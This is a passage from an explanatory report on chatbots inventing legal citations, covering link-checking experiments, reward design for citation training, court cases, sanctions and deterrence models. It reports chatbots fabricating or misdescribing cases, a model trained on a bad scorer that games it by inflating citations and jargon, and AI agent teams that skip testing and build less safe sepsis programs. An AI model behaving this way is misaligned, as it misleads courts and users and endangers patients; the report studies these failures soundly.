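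The researchers then gave three models a small program for testing links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify about a fifth of the final links from GPT-5.1 and Claude, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. The experiment tested only whether a page opens, not whether it supports the claim.

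### Training on citations that check out

Developers can also build citation lookup into training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring program gives each a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns about citations therefore depends on what the scoring program checks.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on legal questions with a deliberately bad scorer that rewarded the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer. Citations rose roughly tenfold, from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer. Correct answers to yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the answers ran out of space before reaching a yes or no. Every case name that Sahoo and Shenk extracted from the trained model's answers passed an automated check for plausible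 form, so they conclude that a checker has to look cases up in a database.

Better scorers check answers against sources. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward with separate parts for existence and support. The existence part is the share of an answer's citations that point to text the model really retrieved. For the support part, another language model judges whether the retrieved text supports each claim fully, partly or not at all. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) also rewards support, by checking whether cited web pages back each factual step towards an answer. The scorer in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compares a whole response with pages from a web search and gives an all-or-nothing reward.

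*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a passage in a published article should cite. The model can choose only from papers it has retrieved through Semantic Scholar, a free index of research, so it cannot cite a nonexistent paper, however the training turns out. The training target is the paper that the article's author cited. This target is imperfect because authors sometimes cite badly and another paper may support the passage just as well.

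Mata's lawyers needed to support the claim that a bankruptcy pauses the Convention's deadline, and the difference between the two checks is easiest to see on that claim. The table shows a simplified reward for one answer under three scorers.

| Answer | Counts citations | Checks existence | Checks existence and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites *Varghese*, which is invented | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cites *In re Rimstat*, which is real but about attorney misconduct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
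| Cites *New Pentax Film*, which is real and on point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports finding no case | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A scorer that checks only whether a citation exists gives *Rimstat* the same reward as *New Pentax Film*. Training a model with that scorer could therefore replace fabricated citations with misrepresentations of real authorities, which are harder for a judge or opponent to notice. Also checking whether the authority supports the claim helps only to the extent that the model doing the checking is reliable. When Demir removed the correct holding from a set of multiple-choice questions, generative models still picked one of the wrong holdings 38% to 86% of the time.

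The bottom row shows the problem that Kalai and colleagues identified. Under all three scorers, a model that honestly reports finding nothing scores no higher than one that invents a case. *DR Tulu*'s existence score has the same problem, because an answer with no citations gets zero, as does an answer with only invented ones. The score does encourage a model to drop an invented citation when a real one remains. To teach a model to report that it found nothing, the scorer would have to put invented citations below zero or give some credit for abstaining.

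### Whether better models will end the problem

Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem will not correct itself as models improve, but their experiment covered only one company's free default models up to late 2025. It can't show what a paying user gets from a stronger model, and none of the experiments above measured invented citations in the strongest models of late 2026. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post about the same research, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson make the narrower, better-supported claim that rates are probably not improving in free or low-cost models.

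Free default models still matter a great deal in court because self-represented litigants, who account for most of the recorded US cases, are the least likely to have a paid subscription. More citations per document can also offset a lower error rate. If a model halves its error rate but cites twice as many cases, the average brief contains as many invented ones as before.

Even so, the optimists have a good argument about invented citations in particular. None of the later ChatGPT models came close to GPT-3.5's 25%, and the link-testing experiment cut dead links to under 1% without any new training. A chatbot could probably reduce invented legal citations in a similar way by looking up every case before displaying it, at least for cases that free databases cover. Liu and colleagues ask companies to build such checks into their free versions, or to have weaker models decline legal questions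 or pass them to stronger ones. How quickly invented cases disappear may depend more on those product decisions than on how much case law the next model memorises. Misrepresented authorities will probably last longer, because looking up a case doesn't show whether the chatbot described it correctly, and the models that might judge this still make many mistakes.

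## Why a check that takes minutes is skipped

Schwartz looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and carried on. Many lawyers in later cases told judges that they had never looked. Some were careless, but skipping the check can also be a reasonable gamble for the person who would have to do it, even when it is bad for everybody else. People who handle the citation later make similar gambles, and each has some reason to assume that somebody else has already checked.

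### The filer's gamble

A filer who thinks only about money will check a draft if

*c* < *q* × *d* × *L*

Here *c* is the cost of the check and *q* is the chance that the draft contains a fabricated citation. As before, *d* is the detection probability. *L* is what the filer loses if caught, including any fine, the other side's fees, unpaid hours and damage to their reputation. The right-hand side is the expected loss from filing the draft unchecked.

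In an invented example, a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs two hours to look up and read every source in a brief, so *c* is $600. The chance of a fabrication is 5%, the detection probability is 30%, and getting caught costs $10,000. The expected loss from skipping the check is 0.05 × 0.30 × $10,000 = $150, which is less than the $600 the check costs. Over 100 such briefs, the lawyer would save $60,000 by never checking. About five briefs would contain a fabrication, somebody would notice one or two of them, and the losses would average $15,000.

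The answer depends heavily on *q*, the chance of a fabrication. With the other figures fixed, the full check is worth doing once *q* exceeds 20%, and an unedited draft from a free chatbot may be well above that. At 53%, the rough figure for a GPT-5.1 draft with eleven citations, the expected loss is $1,590, and skipping the check is a mistake even for a completely selfish lawyer. A *q* of 5% is more plausible for a lawyer who uses a better tool or takes only a few citations from it.

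Even at 5%, checking only that the cited cases exist can be worth doing. At two minutes per citation, looking up eleven cases takes 22 minutes and costs $110, slightly less than the expected loss. Rodriguez is right that lawyers have a financial incentive to skip the inquiry that Rule 11 requires, but on these figures the incentive mostly affects reading the sources, which takes longer. It doesn't fully explain why so many lawyers also skipped the lookup.

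### What lawyers told the judges

For 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, reporters used Charlotin's database to find cases, then pulled the court records in which lawyers explained themselves. Their accounts show several ways a check can fail to happen, but not how common each one is, because these lawyers had been caught and were often trying to limit their punishment.

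Some lawyers believed that *q* was close to zero. One in South Carolina blamed haste and a "naïve understanding of the technology". In Minneapolis, Frederic Knaak gave an AI program cases that he said he had researched himself, and expected it to write a brief citing them. The Hennepin County District Court's *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025) records that the brief cited several nonexistent cases and that he had not checked any of the citations. His expectation was understandable, since a human assistant given a folder of cases would probably have used them.

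Experience can strengthen this kind of trust. A lawyer in Washington, D.C. had used an AI research tool from Lexis since the previous summer without noticing a problem. The lawyer ignored the tool's warning to double-check citations and later filed a brief that cited a nonexistent case. If 5% of drafts contain a fabrication, a lawyer's first ten drafts have a 60% chance of all being clean, and the first twenty have a 36% chance. Many lawyers will therefore conclude from experience that the tool is safe. Those who don't check will conclude this sooner, because they will count drafts with unnoticed fabrications as clean.

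At the 1.23% error rate of the best GPT-4o release, a lawyer who looks up every citation will find about 80 real cases for each invented one. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare, and a busy lawyer may start looking up only the citations that seem odd. This shortcut works for typing errors but not so well for invented citations, which usually look normal. Nobody seems to have measured how lawyers' checking changes after a long run of clean drafts, so this part of the explanation is plausible but unproven.

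Other lawyers thought they had checked their citations. One in Louisiana said she had verified hers with Westlaw Precision, and learned only afterwards that its research was AI-assisted. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal from 2025, the lawyer wrote his own drafts, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI tools to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), the court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. Asking a second chatbot about a quotation is a weak check if that chatbot doesn't open the case.

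Deadlines can also lead lawyers to skip checks. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file a brief gave it to a paralegal and said there was no time to review the draft carefully. Lawyers in Michigan lost their internet connection shortly before a midnight deadline, with about 1,500 pages of exhibits to file, and blamed the disruption for a lapse in their usual verification. On a night like that, two hours of checking could make a lawyer miss the deadline, and meeting it may be worth far more than $600. Other lawyers mentioned illness or the death of a spouse. Pfefferkorn points out that lawyers made mistakes under this kind of strain long before AI. AI tools are supposed to relieve the strain, which must be especially attractive to someone who practises alone, but they also gave lawyers another way to make mistakes.

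Most often, though, the lawyers blamed their assistants. A Florida lawyer with little experience of appeals hired a freelance paralegal, read the draft and filed it without reviewing the authorities it cited. A Hawaii lawyer had hired a temporary attorney they had worked with before and trusted. An Arizona lawyer said the firm had relied on a brief writer's "professionalism and prior performance".

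Trusting a colleague's citations used to be safer. When a draft cited a case, somebody had almost certainly come across that case, and the likely errors were a wrong page number or an exaggerated holding. A citation no longer shows that anyone has come across the case. After a Texas lawyer's law clerk used AI without his knowledge, the lawyer banned it in his office and told his staff to give him a printout of every case they cite, with the relevant passage marked. The printout rule is probably more useful than the ban, because he can see whether his staff have followed it.

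### Why three checkers can miss more than one

Adding people to the chain may help less than it should, because someone who expects colleagues to check the citations has less reason to do it. If three people each look up the citations in 90% of documents, and their lapses are unrelated, all three will skip the same document only one time in a thousand. But that calculation assumes each person works as hard as they would alone.

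The table gives invented figures for 1,000 filings that each contain a fabrication, on the assumption that anyone who looks will find it.

| Who checks | How often each person looks | How their lapses are related | Fabrications missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, who knows nobody else will | 90% | – | 100 |
| Three people, each as careful as if alone | 90% | Independent | 1 |
| Three people who count on each other | 40% | Independent | 216 |
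| Three people who count on each other | 40% | All skip the same filings | 600 |

In the third row, each person skips 60% of the filings. If their lapses are independent, all three skip the same filing 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so together they miss more than twice as many fabrications as one person who feels solely responsible. Three checkers do worse than that person whenever each checks less than about 54% of the filings.

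The last row is worse because the extra checkers add nothing. Lapses coincide when people skip a check for the same reason. A brief from a respected firm reassures the co-counsel, the opponent and the judge, and a late draft leaves everyone on the team short of time.

*Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, shows how this happens. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI to outline a brief and sent the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates, who worked it into the text. His colleagues did not ask whether he had used AI, and he later wrote, in a statement quoted by the ABA Journal, that he had failed to tell them. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations, according to the 2025 sanctions order filed in the federal trial court that covers Los Angeles (C.D. Cal.). About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some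 way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist.

The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge appointed as special master to handle a dispute over access to documents. Both sides filed at the same time, so State Farm's lawyers had no chance to catch the errors in a reply. Wilner found the plaintiff's authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked them up. He could not confirm two of them and emailed the lawyers. K&L Gates sent a corrected brief the same day that left out those two citations but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. An associate thanked him for catching the mistakes. Even after a direct warning, the lawyers apparently treated Wilner's partial check as a complete one. Wilner wrote that he had almost included the false material in an order.

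In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, out-of-state lawyers for both the plaintiff and the city used AI without verifying its output. The local lawyers on each side had signed the briefs without reviewing them, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. The sanctions order notes that the court took up the matter on its own initiative, which suggests that neither side had reported the other's invented cases. In a Delaware case, local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. He accepted responsibility for the errors and was not fined, though the other two lawyers were. A local lawyer's signature is supposed to be an extra safeguard, but it can't be one if the brief arrives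 too late to read.

A recent experiment found a comparable pattern among AI agents, which don't face the same work and family pressures as people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming job either to one AI agent or to a team of nine, a manager and eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the data provided, so the researchers could see which one the agents sacrificed.

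Teams built less safe programs than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two. The researchers had another model read the transcripts to find out why. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real patient records, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the single agents' average advantage across all five models from 24 points to 4.

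Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that bystanders are slower to help when others are present. The 84% is a statistical association, since the researchers did not control which teams ran the tests. In a second job, building a news recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly. Nobody has repeated the experiment with other companies' models.

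The attempted remedies are most relevant to courts. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably close it either. The best results came from naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and having the manager write a document of safety requirements. Rule 11 is closer to telling every coder that it is responsible, because it makes everyone who signs a paper responsible without giving anyone the specific job of opening the cases.

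The two settings differ in that the coders were not skipping a task they knew was theirs. Each did its assigned piece, and none was assigned to test the whole. Something similar happened in *Lacey*, though, where one lawyer was to prepare an outline and others were to turn it into a brief, and no one checked the citations because neither job clearly included it.

### What an opponent gains by looking

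Opposing lawyers should be the best of the later checkers, because they want the brief to be wrong and have no reason to go easy on it out of respect for a colleague's reputation. In January 2026, Amazon asked a Seattle judge to order the lawyers for a group of customers to explain citation errors in one of their filings. Law360's *Amazon Shoppers' Counsel Admit To AI Errors In Motion* (2026) reports that one firm's use of AI had caused the errors and that its co-counsel, the much better-known Boies Schiller Flexner, had failed to catch them.

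Opponents also have to decide whether a check is worth its cost. If a full check costs $600 and 5% of briefs contain a fabrication, the check pays for itself only if finding a fabrication is worth at least $12,000 to the opponent. That figure is too high when the opponent has to read the main cases anyway to answer the argument. But it fits the many citations that support routine points, and briefs that the opponent expects to defeat on other grounds.

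Knaak filed his unchecked brief in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a long-running dispute between a landlord and a tenant. The brief asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration. The landlord's lawyer, John Braun, did not look up the cases in the brief and told the judge he had thought he didn't need to, because he had the winning argument. Judge Laurie Miller ruled for him, denying the request because the arbitration agreement did not cover the dispute. She found the nonexistent cases herself when she looked up the main authorities to read them.

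Miller did not sanction Braun, who had cited nothing false, but she called his failure to check troubling and wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". Her concern is reasonable, although his decision not to check did his client little harm. Checking would mostly have benefited the court and anyone who might later have relied on a ruling based on the false cases. A lawyer who bills by the hour could reasonably wonder who should pay for the time.

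The California appeal court gave opponents a stronger reason to check citations. In *Noland*, it fined the lawyer who had filed the fabricated quotations but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports that the judges noted that the other side had not alerted them to the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only from the court's own order. The opponents lost a possible fee award partly because they had missed the fabrications, and also because they had filed no sworn statement of their fees.

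Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* takes *Noland* to mean that lawyers should check an opponent's citations to protect themselves financially. That is sensible advice, but it goes further than the ruling, which did not make fee awards depend on detection in every case. The judges said only that such awards would sometimes be appropriate, and they declined to make one in *Noland*.

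Lawyers disagree about how far their duty to check citations should extend to an opponent's filings. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a slippery slope. He said a lawyer might once have double-checked an opponent's citation only if it seemed questionable or supported more than a routine point, but he accepts that this is no longer good enough. April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these rulings, argues that representing a client properly already includes reading the cases the other side relies on.

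Dawson's view is easier to accept for cited cases that matter to the outcome, because a careful opponent would read those anyway. Extending the duty to every citation would shift much of the burden from the filer who created the problem to the opponent. It might also encourage filers to rely on their opponents, as K&L Gates seems to have relied on Wilner.

Inventing a citation takes far less work than exposing it, so the burden on the other side can be large. *Ferris v. Amazon*, summarised by the law firm Ropes & Gray, is an example. In April 2025, a Mississippi judge sanctioned a self-represented plaintiff for citing false authorities produced by generative AI. A chatbot can write such a citation in seconds, but the opponent then has to look for the case. Proving that a case does not exist usually takes longer than finding a real one, which normally turns up on the first search. After a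 failed search, the opponent still has to rule out a typing error, an unpublished decision or a gap in the database.

Suppose a motion contains eleven citations, two of them invented. If each real case takes two minutes to find and each invented one takes half an hour to rule out, the opponent spends 78 minutes checking citations before starting a reply, and the judge may have to repeat much of the work. The judge must then decide what to do about the invented citations. Bloomberg Government describes a New York magistrate judge who found five nonexistent cases in a motion and had to study the law on AI misconduct instead of deciding what he called "a routine matter of civil procedure".

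In *Lacey*, Wilner's fees for dealing with the false citations were about $26,100, and State Farm's lawyers said preparing their brief and attending the hearing cost nearly $25,000. The plaintiff's firms had to pay $31,100 of this. That left State Farm with about $20,000 in costs, though it would have spent some of that money on the brief anyway. The filer's inequality includes only the share of these costs that a court makes the filer pay. That share may be small for self-represented litigants, who may be unable to pay much. They also have no licence or professional reputation to lose, and the check is harder for those who have never used a legal database. The imbalance is therefore likely to be greatest in cases involving self-represented litigants, which make up most of the American record.

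### Invented law in judges' own orders

A fabricated citation can end up in a ruling if nobody catches it. In many American state courts, judges ask the lawyers to draft orders for them to sign, so one side's error can become the court's.

*Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, seems to have gone wrong this way. The wife asked the trial court to reopen the divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before it went through. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, opposed the request with a document that cited two nonexistent cases, among other fakes. The court's order refusing the request cited the same two cases. According to the order, Lynch had prepared it, though Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, made no finding about who had put the cases there. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)*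 (2025) called it the first example its author had seen of a court noting that a judge had included such a citation.

The wife pointed out the two fake citations on appeal. Lynch's brief did not address the point, and 11 of the 15 cases it cited were nonexistent or irrelevant. The appeal judges cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing.

They also had to deal with a legal presumption that the trial court had followed the law. The presumption saves appeal courts from redoing everything, but it makes them rely on an earlier checker. Because the wife had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing, an appeal court could not normally have reviewed the trial judge's factual findings. The two invented cases were enough to overcome the presumption. If the order had not cited them, or if she had not noticed them, her appeal might well have ended differently.

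Georgia's appeals court faced the problem again in June 2026, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. The plaintiffs' attorneys had drafted the trial court's faulty order (Berman, 2026, *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*).

In a California dispute over a pet dog, the side that should have objected to invented cases ended up spreading them. Torres Campos wanted shared custody of the dog. His former partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter refusing the request. Torres's lawyer replied without noticing, then drafted a proposed order that treated the cases as real, and the trial court adopted it. Both lawyers and the judge had missed a chance to look the cases up. According to the ABA Journal, the appeal court agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on them but held that Torres had forfeited the argument because his own lawyer had put the fakes in the draft order.

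Federal judges usually have staff to help draft rulings, but two judges still issued faulty ones in the summer of 2025. In New Jersey, Neals issued an opinion on 30 June in a securities case involving CorMedix. He later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research. FedScoop quotes him as writing that the intern did so "without authorization, without disclosure" and against his chambers' policy. In Mississippi, Wingate (2025) had to explain an order of 20 July that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions* reports that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to compile information from the docket. The court then published an early draft that had not gone through the usual review by several lawyers.

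The errors went beyond invented citations. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists complaints that Wingate's order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the state law, made claims that the record did not support and referred to four people who did not appear in the case. Checking that the cited cases exist would have missed all of these errors, but comparing the draft with the case file could have caught them.

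In both cases the defendants' lawyers caught errors that the judges' staff had missed. Mississippi's attorney general, who represented the defendants, filed a motion about Wingate's order. In the CorMedix case, according to a letter from Senator Grassley, defence lawyers wrote to Neals on 22 July, about three weeks after the opinion, and the court responded the next day. Both judges withdrew their rulings. Lawyers have good reason to read a ruling against their client closely, and these defendants had a state legal department and a large law firm to do it. Someone who loses a family case without a lawyer has just as much reason to check the ruling but far less help, so faulty orders in those cases may be more likely to survive.

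The two judges also changed how their offices work. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Neals put a ban on AI drafting into writing and added several levels of review. Wingate now requires a second independent review, and his staff must print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. The printouts are probably the stronger protection, because a second reviewer may come to rely on the first. But they only help if they come from a legal database, and most of the copies Schwartz produced in *Mata* did not.

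## Sanctions and whether they deter

Courts have little control over how often chatbots invent cases, but a good deal over *L*, what a filer loses if caught. Since *Mata*, American judges have fined lawyers, made them pay the other side's fees, removed them from cases and dismissed their clients' claims. It is hard to tell whether these sanctions make other filers check their citations. Penalties have grown, but their size may matter less than the chance of getting caught, which nobody knows.

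### How Rule 11 works

Courts impose most of the federal penalties under Rule 11. A filer certifies a paper when signing or submitting it and again when later relying on it, so a lawyer who keeps defending an invented case after a warning can break the rule a second time.

Rodriguez describes how the rule has swung between leniency and severity. From 1938, courts punished only bad faith, and for about forty years they rarely punished anyone. In 1983 the Supreme Court switched to an objective test, based on whether the filer had made an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", and required judges to sanction every violation. Critics complained that this discouraged new legal arguments. A 1993 amendment kept the objective test but made sanctions optional and limited them to what is enough to deter the filer and others in a similar position.

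| | The opponent asks for a sanction | The court acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The opponent sends the filer the motion, then waits 21 days before filing it | The judge orders the filer to explain the conduct (a show-cause order) |
| If the filer withdraws or corrects the paper | The motion cannot go ahead if this happens within the 21 days | The judge can still impose a sanction |
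| Test | Objective reasonableness | Differs between appeals courts |
| Who receives the money | The court, or the opponent as legal fees | The court |

Judges have generally started sanctions proceedings over invented citations themselves, so an opponent who spent hours exposing a fake case often cannot claim fees under Rule 11. Some judges have awarded fees by also relying on their other powers.

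The appeals courts disagree about what a judge must find before sanctioning a lawyer on the judge's own initiative. Most apply the objective test, according to Rodriguez, but three look for conduct "akin to contempt" of court. The Second Circuit (2003), which covers New York, requires bad faith. It reasoned that a lawyer who gets no chance to withdraw a filing needs more protection.

In *United States v. Cohen*, a lawyer who cited three nonexistent cases avoided sanctions because the judge found no bad faith (Furman, 2024). His client Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, wanted an early end to the court supervision that followed his prison sentence. Cohen found the cases with Google's chatbot Bard, which he took for a "super-charged search engine", and emailed them to his lawyer, David Schwartz (not the Schwartz of *Mata*). Schwartz assumed that another lawyer, Danya Perry, had found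 them, and because of her reputation he did not look them up. The prosecutors didn't notice that the cases were fake, and Perry reported it after she joined the case. Furman called Schwartz's conduct "perhaps even grossly negligent" but imposed no sanction under Rule 11, which covers only civil cases and which he applied by analogy. The other powers he considered also required bad faith.

Castel, in the same circuit, did find bad faith in *Mata*. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* quotes his reasons, including "acts of conscious avoidance". Steven Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, found nothing and kept quiet. David Schwartz had not looked up any of the cases he cited, and could honestly say that he never imagined they were fake. Under a bad-faith test, a lawyer who never checks can therefore fare better than one who checks and ignores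 the result. Under an objective test, both would probably be sanctioned. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a federal court in California that treated a lawyer's intentions as irrelevant.

### From no penalty to suspension

Courts do not always sanction lawyers who cite invented cases. Law360's *Buchalter Won't Be Sanctioned For 'Hallucinated' AI Citations* reports that a federal judge in Oregon imposed no formal sanction because he was satisfied with the steps the lawyers had taken to remedy the problem.

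Court fines are usually modest. Rodriguez lists the monetary sanctions in 41 federal cases against lawyers, up to November 2025. Courts imposed or recommended a fine in 31 of them, and the median total was $2,000. No single lawyer's fine exceeded $7,500.

In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, Lagesen (2025) set the Oregon Court of Appeals' fines at $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each made-up quotation or misstatement of law. The lawyer in that case owed $2,000 because he had cited two invented cases and attributed one false statement of law to a real case. He had apologised without clearly explaining what happened, which gave the court little reason to think he would change. If he stayed on the case, he had to certify that he had read every source in his next brief and had not drafted it with generative AI.

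A lawyer can use the tariff to estimate the expected fine for not checking a citation. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) suggests counting the citations in a draft, calculating the penalty if all of them were invented, and comparing it with the cost of checking. That greatly overstates the risk, because most citations are real and some invented ones go unnoticed. With GPT-5.1's error rate of 6.57% and the 30% detection probability from the earlier example, the expected fine is about $10 per citation (0.0657 × 0.30 × $500), the same as the cost of two minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. At the 1.23% error rate of the best GPT-4o release, the expected fine is under $2, and the tariff alone would not justify the lookup.

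The court also departs from its schedule of fines. William Ghiorso's brief contained at least 15 false citations and nine false quotations, which came to at least $16,500 under the schedule. In March 2026 the court capped his fine at $10,000. ComplexDiscovery attributes the cap to his new verification procedures, while ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* emphasises his serious health problems. If lawyers come to expect a cap, they will expect no extra fine for fabrications beyond it.

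Fee awards can be far larger than fines. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, a federal judge applied the state tariff to 15 invented cases and eight false quotations, which came to $15,500. He later added $94,704.38 for the defendants' fees and costs, and Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) puts the total at $110,204.38. The out-of-state lead lawyer owed most of the total. The local lawyer had to pay 15% of the fees and costs because he had not participated meaningfully in the case, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026).

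The judge also dismissed the claims permanently. The defendants said that Couvrette, who had often represented herself in court, had probably used AI to draft the briefs. She and her lead lawyer offered no other explanation, and the judge wrote that their silence "speaks volumes", according to the ABA Journal. If she did draft them, the dismissal was less harsh than it would have been for a client who had simply trusted her lawyers. Couvrette said she would appeal.

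In *Byoplanet International, LLC v. Johansson* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), a Florida lawyer named James Paul kept filing invented material after several warnings. On 25 April 2025, a defendant told the court that a complaint written by Paul did not cite any case correctly. Paul answered with an invented case, which supposedly held that courts do not dismiss claims over citation errors. He later blamed time pressure for a brief he had filed 13 days early. When the judge ordered him to explain himself, his response contained two more false quotations, both about when courts may impose sanctions. The judge dismissed four lawsuits and made Paul pay $85,567.75 for the time his opponents had spent on the tainted filings.

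Other judges have decided that financial penalties are not enough. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers for a former state prison commissioner, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reports that the same court issued a harsher ruling in March 2026, in *Rivera v. Triad Properties*. The judge barred a lawyer from practising in that court for three months, disqualified him and his firm from the case, and ordered them to pay more than $47,000 in fees.

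Ohio's Supreme Court went further on 24 November 2026, when it indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, who had cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city of Cleveland. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when a federal judge asked for copies, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. She admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her at a hearing. The fake cases were only part of the reason for the suspension. Wilson had also neglected other clients, one couple had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, and she had paid none of her court-ordered penalties.

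English judges have a similar range of powers. In *Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court listed public criticism, orders to pay costs, striking out a case, referral to a professional regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. Contempt requires more than carelessness, but a regulator can discipline a lawyer for incompetence. The court decided against contempt proceedings and referred the lawyers to their regulators.

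A lawyer who is fined can also lose later work. T. Michael Morgan paid a $1,000 fine in Wyoming in 2025 after his name appeared on motions that cited eight invented cases. Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that a Massachusetts judge refused to let him appear in a case there in May 2026, partly because of the Wyoming sanction. For a lawyer with a national practice, being kept out of one case could easily cost more than the fine.

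### Certainty, severity and speed

According to deterrence theory, a punishment discourages misconduct to the extent that it is certain, severe and swift. In the simple model of the filer's gamble, certainty and severity matter equally, so a 20% chance of losing $10,000 has the same expected cost as a 10% chance of losing $20,000.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on crime in 2013 and found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of getting caught deters people than that the severity of punishment does. This is probably because people who expect to get away with something give little thought to the penalty. His evidence came mainly from policing and prison sentences, and lawyers may pay more attention to severity because they have a licence to protect. Nobody seems to have tested this on fabricated citations. But several of the lawyers who explained themselves to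 judges had not realised their citations were fabricated, so a larger fine would probably have done little to deter them.

The certainty of punishment depends on whether somebody notices the fabrication and whether the court then punishes it. Rodriguez lists 50 federal cases in which a court decided whether to sanction a lawyer under Rule 11 over invented or distorted authorities. The court imposed sanctions in 43 of them. He left out cases that ended with a warning, so the true share is lower. Still, a penalty is already likely once a judge formally takes up the matter, so there is probably more room to improve detection.

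Sanctions are also slow. Cleveland told the court about Wilson's citations roughly two weeks after she filed them, in the spring of 2025. The fine came that October and the suspension 13 months later. In *ByoPlanet*, almost five weeks passed between the defendant's first complaint and the judge's order to explain. In that time Paul put invented material into at least ten more filings across several cases. A quick order to produce copies of the cited cases might have prevented more harm than the large award that followed.

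### When inspectors respond to fines

Raising the fine might also reduce checking, because opponents and judges who expect heavy penalties to keep filers honest have less reason to check citations. Game theorists model this problem as an "inspection game", and the political scientist George Tsebelis used the argument in 1989 to question whether harsher penalties reduce crime.

Suppose that each filer either looks up every citation, at a cost of *c*, or skips the check. An inspector, who may be an opponent or a judge, looks up the citations in a share *p* of filings and finds any fabrication there. As before, *q* is the chance that an unchecked draft contains one. Skipping costs the filer *q* × *p* × *L* on average, so the filer is indifferent when

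*p* = *c* / (*q* × *L*)

Each inspection costs the inspector *k*, and finding a fabrication is worth *B*. If a share *s* of filers skip the check, an inspection brings in *s* × *q* × *B* on average, so the inspector is indifferent when

*s* = *k* / (*q* × *B*)

If every filer checked, inspectors would stop looking, and filers could safely start skipping. If every filer skipped, inspectors would look at everything, and filers would be better off checking. The outcome is stable only where both equations hold. The fine is part of *L*, which appears only in the equation for inspections, so it doesn't affect the share of filers who skip. That share depends on the inspector's costs and rewards.

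Here is an example for 1,000 filings. Looking up all the citations costs either side $110, *q* is 5%, *L* is $10,000 and *B* is $5,000. The filer's $110 lookup cost, *q* and *L* come from the earlier example, and the other figures are invented.

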